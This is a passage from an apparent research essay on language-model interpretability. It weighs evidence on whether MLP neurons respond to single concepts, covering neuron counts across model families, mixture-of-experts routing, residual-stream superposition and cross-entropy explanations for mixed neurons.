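### Objections from size, routing and text

The finding that 92.2% of activations can be removed comes from one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models in a post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed many more of them.

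| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody can read 286,000 activations for every token, so this count is a serious obstacle to explaining a whole prediction. It doesn't show that individual neurons mix concepts, as the post's title might suggest, because a large model could need more neurons if each one covers a narrower concept. The test also becomes slightly stricter as models improve, since 2.9% of a lower loss is fewer nats.

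The post also raises two problems with the original measurement. First, Tigges and colleagues left untouched an additional expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Second, they ranked neurons layer by layer. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still small.

The second problem is that a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it might look selective because the router has already removed most other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting seemed to explain much of the effect. The test has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. Routing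 also cannot explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts.

The choice of text could affect all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing nonsense, jailbreaks, strange tokens and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. These are cases where a model might behave unexpectedly and an explanation would be most valuable. Shilov and colleagues drew most of their prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. A neuron that seems to have one function in such material could have another in text the researchers never examined.

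### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons mostly respond to single concepts, the network may still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer near full capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that superposition is everywhere in a model. It would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worth it. The residual stream needs compression more than the MLPs do. Goodfire's VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into separate parts, also found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons.

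In Llama-3.1-8B, features have more need to overlap in the residual stream than within a single MLP. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, or about 459,000 in total, and all of them read from and write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Within one MLP, features need to overlap only if they outnumber the neurons.

The argument from VPD is weaker. A method can find fewer parts than there are neurons because the network uses only that many, or because the method misses some. However, the results on two-word phrases do not refute Linsefors, because a model can recognise a phrase from a combination of neurons without giving the phrase its own overlapping direction. It can recognise French legal text in the same way, from one neuron for French and another for law.

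If Linsefors is right, neurons are the natural units inside an MLP, but researchers would still need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features in the residual stream.

### Exclusive contexts and the cross-entropy argument

If there is no superposition in the MLPs, any neurons that mix concepts need another explanation, and cross-entropy training is one candidate. In the four-feature calculation, merging any pair of concepts works equally well. If language models grouped concepts that way, most neurons would be arbitrary mixtures, but researchers did not find this in strong activations. The version of the argument in which concepts have overlapping predictions fits the evidence better, because training would then favour merging contexts with similar continuations. Broad car neurons in small networks fit this well, as do neurons that respond to something more general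 than a two-word phrase.

Recursive generalization also predicts broad neurons, but it explains them by which concepts a neuron can reach during training rather than by which groupings give the lowest cross-entropy loss. It fits the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" more naturally, since there is no obvious reason why the same words should follow both. Researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring the next-token distributions of concepts that share a neuron. If cross-entropy determines the grouping, those distributions should be more alike than those of random pairs of equally common concepts, even after accounting for how related the concepts seem.

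Suppose a neuron fires on contexts A and B, which never occur together and have different next tokens. Its output vector is fixed, so a positive activation makes both tokens more likely whichever context is present. A mixed neuron from the four-feature calculation would therefore add two concepts at once. The low rate that Shone and Dunlap found suggests that such neurons are uncommon in the cases they sampled.

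This test misses the neuron that adds "John" because both of its contexts need the same token, so cross-entropy training doesn't push the network to separate them at that point either. The test also misses a neuron that activates positively in one context and negatively in another, because it can never add both outputs at once. To find neurons like these, researchers have to examine all the contexts in which a neuron activates strongly, whether positively or negatively, and check whether those contexts have anything else in common.
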